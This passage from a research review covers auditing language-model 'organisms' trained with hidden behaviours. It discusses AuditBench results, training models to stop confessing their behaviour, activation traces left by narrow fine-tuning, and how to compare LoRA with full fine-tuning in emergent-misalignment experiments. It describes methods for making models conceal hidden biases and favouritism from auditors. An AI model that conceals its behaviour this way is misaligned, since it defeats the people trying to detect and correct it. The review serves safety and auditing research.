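| Scaffolded text completion, average over SFT and KTO | 84.6% | About 31% |

Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on conversation-trained models. The document-trained models had learned from raw text about PRISM-4's behaviour, so when the agent asked them to continue raw text, they could reproduce the kind of document that revealed the behaviour.

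Data format may not be the whole explanation. Each document-trained model got 40,000 documents, while each conversation-trained model got 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary chats. With one pass through the data and batches of eight, that is 5,000 weight updates compared with 750. The document-trained models could be easier to audit because they had more training or because no ordinary chats were mixed in. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, also point out that AuditBench did not match how strongly its models showed each behaviour, and a stronger behaviour is easier to notice.

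The best tool also depended on the behaviour. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. No white-box tool helped the agent discover the favouritism toward Anthropic researchers. But when the scaffolded tool had the model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then discovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of the document-trained version and 14 of 16 of the conversation-trained one.

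### Training models not to confess

After the first stage of training, many models admitted their behaviour when asked. To train them not to, Sheshadri and colleagues instructed a Claude model to play PRISM-4 with the same behaviour and got it to confess. They then had a language model rewrite the confessions to remove the admissions. For SFT, they trained the organism on the rewritten answers, and for KTO, they used the rewritten answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones.

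Models trained with KTO confessed less often and were harder to audit. The agent's average success rate across the tools was highest on document-trained models with SFT (51.3%) and lowest on conversation-trained models with KTO (22.2%). In the latter group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Sheshadri and colleagues think KTO is better at teaching concealment because it explicitly penalizes mentioning the behaviour. That is plausible, but SFT used none of the bad examples and had twice KTO's learning rate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective.

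The tools may also have had an advantage on the SFT models because Sheshadri and colleagues developed them on 12 of the 28 SFT models and on none of the KTO models. The results include those 12, so this advantage could account for some of the drop in the tools' performance under KTO.

AuditBench used rank-64 LoRA throughout, which could matter especially for concealment. The adapter that holds the behaviour stayed frozen during concealment training, so the original change remained in the weights. Full fine-tuning would alter the same weights in both stages, which might weaken the behaviour or make it harder to find.

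### Traces in the activations

Document-trained models may also suit white-box tools because narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this by running 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference between the activations h in the middle layer:

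δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

They then translated each average difference into the 20 words it most strongly promoted. At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of these words were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the kind of organism. They also scaled up the difference and added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary requests. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

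Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and tested it on 33 organisms, built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. After five exchanges with each model, the agent had identified at least the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An agent without the results managed this for 39%, even after 50 exchanges. Both agents identified the details much less often, for 30% of organisms with the results and 1% without them.

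The 91% can't be compared directly with AuditBench's 46.9%. Minder and colleagues gave credit for identifying the general subject, while AuditBench required the actual behaviour. Their agent could also compare the organism with the original model, whereas AuditBench's white-box tools used only the organism. An outside auditor of a commercial model will often have no earlier version to compare it with.

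Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's component. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested, so the trace had been lowering it. In two of the models, the replacement also lowered the loss on ordinary web text, as expected from overfitting. The result for the third was unclear because replacing its activations along other directions was disruptive too.

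The paper's main text does not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. Six of the organisms came from Edward Turner and colleagues, who used only LoRA on models of that size. Earlier experiments found that LoRA adapters often push activations along one nearly constant direction, so low-rank training could plausibly strengthen such traces. But the traces can appear without it, because Szablewski and colleagues fully fine-tuned all their organisms and could still read hidden behaviours from many of them. Comparing the strength of the traces would require training models with each method on the same data until they showed the behaviour equally strongly.

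### Does ordinary data hide the traces?

Minder and colleagues found that ordinary conversational fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. They therefore tried mixing general web text with the 40,000 documents used to teach models false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average score never exceeded 2 out of 5. But some of this reduction might be because the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model.

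Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this by matching the strength of the behaviour. They made 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The hidden behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. For each behaviour, they adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until different recipes produced it about equally often. They then applied activation oracles to the activations on unrelated prompts and used a second model to try to infer the behaviour.

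Under this control, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data did not reliably hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons on one of the models, the behaviour was substantially harder to identify in two, easier in two, and about the same in four. But matching the behaviour often required extra training. For the cake facts, the mixed DPO version was trained on about 2.5 times as many examples of the behaviour as the unmixed one, which may have restored the trace. About 36% of the examples in the general dataset used for most of the mixing were duplicates, so the dataset was less varied than intended.

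Other choices made a larger difference:

- Szablewski and colleagues altered or added less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs from one model's original DPO stage, then repeated that stage. The resulting organisms were among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering.
- They also trained new models on answers written by the organisms, using a different base model for each student. The oracles identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in the students and 41.1% in directly trained organisms. For students of DPO-trained teachers the rate was only 5.6%.
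- They taught the submarine behaviour again with newly generated examples. The new organisms showed it about as often, but it was consistently harder to read from their activations.

Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one family tested, so random variation probably doesn't explain the gaps between recipes. But which recipe was easiest to audit often changed with the behaviour or base model. Every organism in this comparison was fully fine-tuned and every AuditBench model used LoRA, so auditing results are sensitive to data and objective under both methods.

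### Organisms closer to ordinary models

An organism can also be unrealistic because training has damaged it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that researchers should check an organism's knowledge, conversation, written reasoning and activations as well as the trained behaviour. The paper examined 80 published LoRA organisms that apply a hidden rule to yes-or-no decisions. Their conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's, and a judge could often tell their reasoning from the original's. Retraining with DPO instead of SFT repaired much of the damage.

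They then used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B to give medical answers biased by a patient's sex, age or race. DPO again preserved more medical accuracy than SFT for all three biases. DPO organisms also kept more of their general abilities in the fully fine-tuned suite of Szablewski and colleagues. The advantage of DPO is therefore one of the few findings about organisms with support under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although the two suites differ in almost everything else.

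Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the trained behaviour. The medical model organisms already had almost no readable activation traces, so extra data could do little to reduce them. In all six comparisons, the extra data made the organisms' written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, because it introduced features such as bulleted lists.

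Their preferred remedy is to average the organism's weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original matrix, W₁ is the model organism's, and q, between 0 and 1, scales the difference between them. For a LoRA adapter, this scaling is the same as multiplying α by q. In one organism with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 hardly changed how often it gave the biased answer, but at 0.6 and below the bias became too weak. As q fell, its medical accuracy and reasoning moved closer to the original model's.

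More realistic model organisms were sometimes easier to audit. A white-box tool detected more of the bias in race-biased organisms with better medical accuracy (a correlation of +0.49), but less of it in sex-biased organisms with better conversational ability (−0.40). These are correlations, so damage to these abilities may not be the cause.

*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) and related work show that later stages of training need not do much extra damage. That paper built a model organism by training on documents, then with SFT, then with reinforcement learning. The model's abilities stayed almost intact. Its preferences became less consistent during the first two stages, but the drop was much smaller than in earlier organisms, and reinforcement learning reduced consistency little further. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training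 on another model's outputs can damage abilities. AuditBench's example conversations came from Claude, so its Llama models may have been damaged in the same way.

### Are artificial organisms too easy?

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually. The traces that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly fine-tuned models support this concern. If ordinary fine-tuning leaves much fainter traces, a tool that detects them could score well on model organisms but fail on a commercial model.

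Model organisms are useful because auditors need cases with known answers. When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. With a model organism, researchers know which flaws they trained in, so they can count the ones the auditor missed. But that doesn't justify treating a success rate on organisms as the chance of finding a fault in a commercial model.

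Known answers are more useful for comparing tools, but only if the comparison gives the same result across training recipes. In AuditBench, white-box tools beat chat alone on one group of models and lost to it on others, so the result may depend on the recipe. Both Sheshadri and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in several ways. Adding fully fine-tuned versions of the AuditBench models would extend this advice to the choice of which parameters to train, but this would take a lot of compute at 70 billion parameters. Starting with the smaller Qwen 3 14B versions that Sheshadri and colleagues also released would take less.

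More realistic model organisms can make the right answer less certain. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) trained models to conceal hard-to-find security flaws while still reporting easy ones. Its main organism stayed close to the original model in general ability. But the original model could not reliably find the hard flaws, so when the organism fails to report one, it may be hiding the flaw or may not have found it.

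## How can an experimenter isolate the effect of the method?

Training the same model on the same data with the same settings isn't a fair way to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, because a learning rate that suits one method rarely suits the other. When Thinking Machines and O'Neill and colleagues tuned the rate for both methods, LoRA's best rate was at least ten times as high as full fine-tuning's. An experimenter who uses one rate for both will therefore undertrain one or overtrain the other, and could mistake the result for an effect of the method.

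### Three ways to set the learning rate

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* shows how much this choice matters. The researchers trained small models of about 400 million parameters to label users' prompts as safe or unsafe. They used the same data, batch size and number of updates for both methods, and at first took the learning rates from earlier research. Later they tried six rates for each method, with five seeds per rate, on an encoder (a model that reads the whole prompt at once). The table gives the encoder's average accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts in that search.

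| How the learning rates were chosen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both (10⁻⁴) | 86.3% to 86.9% | 83.2% |
| Earlier research (2 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full) | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| Best for each (5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA, 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full) | 86.9% | 86.8% |

LoRA does better when both methods use the same learning rate, full fine-tuning does better at the borrowed rates, and the two do about equally well when each uses its best rate. The researchers confirmed the last two results on separate test prompts with 15 seeds per method. Full fine-tuning led by 2.06 percentage points at the borrowed rates (90% interval 1.17 to 2.95), and LoRA led by 0.37 points at the best rates (0.00 to 0.75).

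The experimenters had decided in advance to call the methods equivalent if the whole interval lay within two points of zero. The tuned comparison met this standard, but the first comparison was inconclusive. Setting a margin in advance matters because failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are the same.

The borrowed and tuned rates both have a ten-to-one ratio, so copying the usual ratio is not enough. LoRA was also more sensitive to high rates. At five times the borrowed rates, its accuracy fell to 68.0%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. The scaling rule may have contributed, because with rank 16 and α = 64, the study's rank-stabilized adapters multiplied the update by 16 instead of the standard 4. A rate that works under the standard rule could therefore be too high here.

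The researchers didn't tune the learning rates for their decoder, a model that reads from left to right as chat models do. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA on the decoder by about 2.7 points. Halving LoRA's learning rate in one decoder set-up raised its accuracy by 1.67 points, so the learning rate may explain part of that gap too. The gap disappeared when they trained the decoder to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict (82.7% for LoRA and 82.6% for full fine-tuning). A comparison made with one kind of training answer may therefore not hold for another.

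These figures all measure accuracy on the trained task, so they can't show that the two methods change other behaviour equally. But they show that a gap of two or three points can come entirely from the learning rates. TamperBench gave each method an equal search and likewise found almost no gap between them in refusal removal. Learning rate also strongly affected backdoor removal, even within one method.

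### What to hold equal

Two runs with well-chosen learning rates can still learn different amounts. An experimenter can match the amount learned in several ways, but each can hide a difference between the runs.

| Held equal | What this can hide |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | One method may have learned much more of the task by then |
| Training loss | Models with equal loss can behave differently on other inputs |
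| Skill at the trained task | A poor test of the skill can make unequal models look equal |
| Size of the update | Equal changes to the weights can have unequal effects on behaviour |
| General ability kept | One method may have kept its ability by learning little |

Matching the number of updates is easy but risky, because emergent misalignment tends to appear late in training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, but the timing varied even between two runs of the same model. Qwen3-235B stayed aligned through step 24 of 40 with one seed but only through step 12 with the other. An experimenter who compared those two runs at step 20 would find one aligned and one misaligned, although the method was the same.

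In LoRA fine-tuning, training loss seems to predict misalignment better than the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the rate rises and falls during training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train models on several harmful datasets and found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different schedules and looked for a run that had lower loss than another but was also better aligned. The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more answers. They did not fully fine-tune any models, so we don't know whether full fine-tuning shows the same relationship between loss and misalignment.

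Matching on task skill requires a good test of that skill. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, one model after 11 updates of full fine-tuning and another at the end of rank-8 LoRA training produced insecure code at almost the same rate (3.1% and 3.2%), but the first gave misaligned answers 0.75% of the time and the second 7.4%. This gap would be strong evidence for an effect of the method if the insecure-code rate were a reliable measure of skill. The rate is noisy, however, since it was lower at rank 32 (1.4%) than at rank 8, so equal rates don't show that two models have learned the same amount. Loss on insecure examples kept out of training would be a better measure to match on.

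The size of an update depends on where the experimenter measures it. Mou and colleagues found that LoRA often changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did but changed the activations on harmless requests less, so matching the two methods on one measure would leave them unequal on the other. The change in the model's output probabilities on ordinary text is more relevant to behaviour.

An experimenter can save checkpoints from runs at several learning rates, rather than rely on one match, and plot misalignment against loss for each method, then against skill and against ability. If the points from both methods fall on one curve, the method probably affects only how fast the model moves along it. If the methods produce separate curves, the measure on the horizontal axis can't explain the difference in misalignment between them.

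### Harmless answers to the same prompts

Any fine-tuning can change how a model answers unrelated questions. To separate this from the effect of harmful data, an experimenter trains each method on harmless answers to the same prompts and compares

(LoRA, harmful − LoRA, harmless) − (full, harmful − full, harmless).

In Drake and Eberstadt's main experiment, the gap between the methods is 3.31 − 0.16 = 3.15 percentage points with the controls and 3.07 points without them, so the controls made little difference here.

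Domingues and colleagues have the most extensive evidence on harmless controls, with one for each of their 104 harmful fine-tunes, trained with the same LoRA settings. On their scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible behaviour), the harmful versions averaged 0.233 and the controls −0.023. The shift therefore came mostly from the harmful answers rather than from fine-tuning on the subjects they covered.

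Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 after training on the secure-code control, while no other control scored above 0.090. The controls for the other 12 harmful datasets used exactly the same prompts as the harmful data, but secure code matched insecure code only in subject and format. For this model, some of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on code of any kind.

Drake and Eberstadt describe their secure-code data as answers to the same requests as the insecure-code data, whereas Domingues and colleagues say that the prompts differ. Both seem to use data from the original emergent misalignment study, so an experimenter should compare the secure-code and insecure-code files before treating them as a matched pair. A mismatch could also affect other studies that use secure code as a control.

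### Safety scores read with capability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by how well the model performs the task, then measuring safety. They show why with tests of SafeLoRA, which modifies a finished LoRA update to keep it closer to the model's earlier safety training. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on school mathematics problems.

| Version | Problems solved | Harmful answers |
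|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| LoRA, most accurate run | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate run | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest run | 49.7% | 2.5% |

If a study reported only the safest run, SafeLoRA would seem to erase nearly all the skill the model had gained. If it reported only the harmfulness score, readers would not see that loss. The most accurate run is a much better guide to what SafeLoRA can do. It more than halved the rate of harmful answers and lowered accuracy by less than one point.

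High accuracy on the task doesn't guarantee sensible answers to other questions. After training on multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate LoRA version of Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers 48.7% of the time, up from 27.0% before training. The increase may be largely measurement error, because the judge marked many single-letter answers as unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. In their experiments, answers with high perplexity were often incoherent.

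The choice of safety test also affects the result. After the mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. Experimenters should therefore test both methods on the same prompts with the same judge, preferably using more than one prompt set and more than one judge.

Domingues and colleagues flag a result as doubtful if misalignment rises and average performance on general tests falls by more than five points. Their most misaligned model, Ministral-3-14B, lost 6.7 points, so some of its high misalignment score may reflect lost ability. They exclude any test that overlaps with the training data. For instance, training on wrong mathematics answers lowered scores on a mathematics test by 22.6 points, but the models may have learned to give wrong answers rather than lost the ability to solve the problems.

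### Equal response length

*An Emergent Mirage* shows how an unnoticed difference in the data can produce a false finding. The researchers used LoRA to misalign Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice, then trained it on safe answers to the same questions. The misalignment rate fell sharply after only 40 safe examples. Further training on risky advice did not misalign the model again, so the safe examples seemed to have made it resistant.

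But GPT-4o had written the safe answers, and they were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the risky advice could misalign the model again. The researchers did not test why length mattered, but longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so each safe example may have changed the model more than a risky one did.

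In a comparison of methods, the harmful and harmless training answers should have similar lengths as well as the same prompts. An experimenter should also check how long the trained models' answers are. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, coherent prose answers averaged about 95 words after full fine-tuning and 111 after LoRA. The secure-code model trained with full fine-tuning wrote even longer answers, about 126 words, and was hardly ever misaligned, so length doesn't seem to explain their result.

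*An Emergent Mirage* also tested whether the start of misalignment can be detected from the adapter's weights. Edward Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition in a rank-1 adapter during training. To look for a similar transition, the paper compared the direction in which the weights moved just before and just after each checkpoint. A sudden turn appeared near step 200 in the first phase of training but not in the later phases, and it didn't coincide with the change in the model's answers. The weights showed peaks and troughs throughout, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The pattern was no more consistent in rank-32 adapters. A turn in the weights therefore doesn't reliably identify equivalent stages of training in two runs.

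### How many answers, and how many training runs?

Suppose that one method misaligns 3.4% of a model's answers and the other 0.3%. If every answer were independent, the number needed from each method would be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With these rates,

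n = 7.84 × 0.0358 / 0.00096 ≈ 290.

An experiment of this size would produce about ten misaligned answers with the first method and one with the second. An exact test, which is more reliable for such small counts, would need roughly 350 answers per method.

In practice the answers are not independent, because some questions produce misaligned answers much more often than others. If a study samples m answers to each question, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, then N answers are worth only

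N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Drake and Eberstadt's rates of 3.41% and 0.34% fit 109 and 11 misaligned answers out of 3,200, from four seeds with 800 answers each. If all these answers were independent, the 95% interval for the 3.31-point difference between insecure and secure code under LoRA would be about 2.7 to 4.0 points. The published interval, which allows for variation between questions, is 0.84 to 6.28. It is so much wider that the 3,200 answers are worth only about 180 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.04.

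With that correlation, 100 answers to each of eight questions give as much information as about 160 independent answers, while eight answers to each of 100 questions give as much as about 625. Sampling more answers to the same eight questions can't raise the first figure above 8/0.04 = 200. Using more questions also makes it less likely that a few unusual ones decide the result. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original researchers picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to them were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

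Small samples are especially misleading when they contain no misaligned answers. In one of Drake and Eberstadt's tests, a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 38 coherent prose answers, none of them misaligned. If the true rate of misaligned answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁸, which is 5% when p is 7.6% and 2.5% when p is 9.3%. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 8% or 9%. Their LoRA version of the same model had a rate of 6.6%, and a model with that rate would produce no misaligned answers in 38 about 7% of the time.

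Combining this test with the other three prompt conditions narrows the interval to about 0.4% to 3.0%, entirely below the interval for LoRA (4.3% to 10.1%).

Even thousands of answers from one model are evidence about only one training run. A new seed changes the order of the data and the adapter's random starting values, and can change the result. Llama-3.1-70B was significantly misaligned with one of Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds but not with the other. One of Drake and Eberstadt's four LoRA seeds produced too few misaligned answers for them to estimate a persona direction. Domingues and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.560 to 0.569 for Ministral-3-14B's average score, but they used a single seed and warn that the interval doesn't include variation between training runs.

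Behaviour outside the training task can vary much more between seeds than performance on it. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, accuracy on the training task typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points between seeds. The share of harmless prompts that a model wrongly flagged as unsafe had a standard deviation as high as 13 to 18 points. The paper also cites a simulation in which comparisons with one run per method showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three quarters of the real ones.

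It gives a formula for the smallest difference that an experiment can detect with 80% power,

2.8 × σ × √(2/n),

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per method. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate averaged 24.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over three seeds. With the same variation under both methods, three seeds each could detect a difference of about 5.7 points and 15 seeds each a difference of 2.6. The formula is optimistic for three seeds, because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ.

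A fourth seed per method is especially useful because it can bring the result below the usual 5% significance threshold without any assumption about how the rates vary. Suppose that every LoRA run is more misaligned than every full fine-tuning run. If the method made no difference, a split this clean in either direction would occur one time in ten with three seeds per method and one time in 35 with four. Three seeds are still enough to reveal an unstable result.

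### A smallest useful design

A useful comparison needs two fine-tuning methods, a harmful dataset and a matched harmless one, a learning-rate sweep for each method, and at least three seeds. Drake and Eberstadt's bad and good medical advice would suit a first experiment. Its answers come in matched pairs, and full fine-tuning on the bad advice reliably misaligns a 7-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning at that size fits on two H100 GPUs. The experiment could have three stages.

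1. Train each method on the harmful data at five learning rates, each about three times the last, with one seed. This takes ten runs. Choose the rate with the lowest loss on examples kept out of training, and extend the sweep if the best rate is at either end.
2. Train each method at its chosen rate on the harmful and harmless data, with three new seeds for each combination. This takes 12 runs.
3. Ask all 22 models at least 100 questions, with about eight answers to each, and test their general ability. Use the checkpoints to plot misalignment against loss.

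Experimenters shouldn't use the misalignment rate to choose the learning rate, because picking the most misaligned run for each method would favour whichever method varied more. They shouldn't use the final test either. In an early search, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* chose LoRA's learning rate on its test prompts and gained 1.04 to 1.34 points. It calculated that picking the best of several rates on those prompts could by itself produce a gain of 1.03 points, so it switched to separate data.

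With three seeds, this design could detect a gap like the one Nghiem and colleagues found on harmful advice, where full fine-tuning misaligned Qwen2.5-7B about twice as often as their small adapters did. It probably couldn't detect a difference of two or three points. An experimenter would also learn little about insecure code, which hardly misaligns models of this size.

Other researchers can check the comparison only if they know the settings.

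| Part of the experiment | What to report |
|---|---|
| Weights trained | All weights, or the LoRA rank, α, scaling rule and matrices adapted |
| Training | Objective, optimizer, learning rate and schedule, batch size, number of updates, seeds |
| Precision | Bits per weight in training and in testing, and whether the adapter was merged |
| Data | Number of examples, prompt format, average answer length, whether the control shares the prompts |
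| Measurement | Questions, answers per question, judge, thresholds, and shares of code, refusals and incoherent answers |
| Results for every run | Loss on held-out examples, task skill, general ability, and misalignment as a share of all answers and of coherent ones |

Training details that seem minor can matter. Domingues and colleagues set their batch size in tokens instead of examples, so each update included fewer examples when the examples were longer. Africa and Mani give α as 32 to 64, so the strength of the update is uncertain by a factor of two. But they do report that their smaller models made two passes over the emergent-misalignment data with five seeds, while their 70-billion-parameter models made seven passes with one seed. Readers can therefore see that a difference between the large and small models could come from the training instead of the size.
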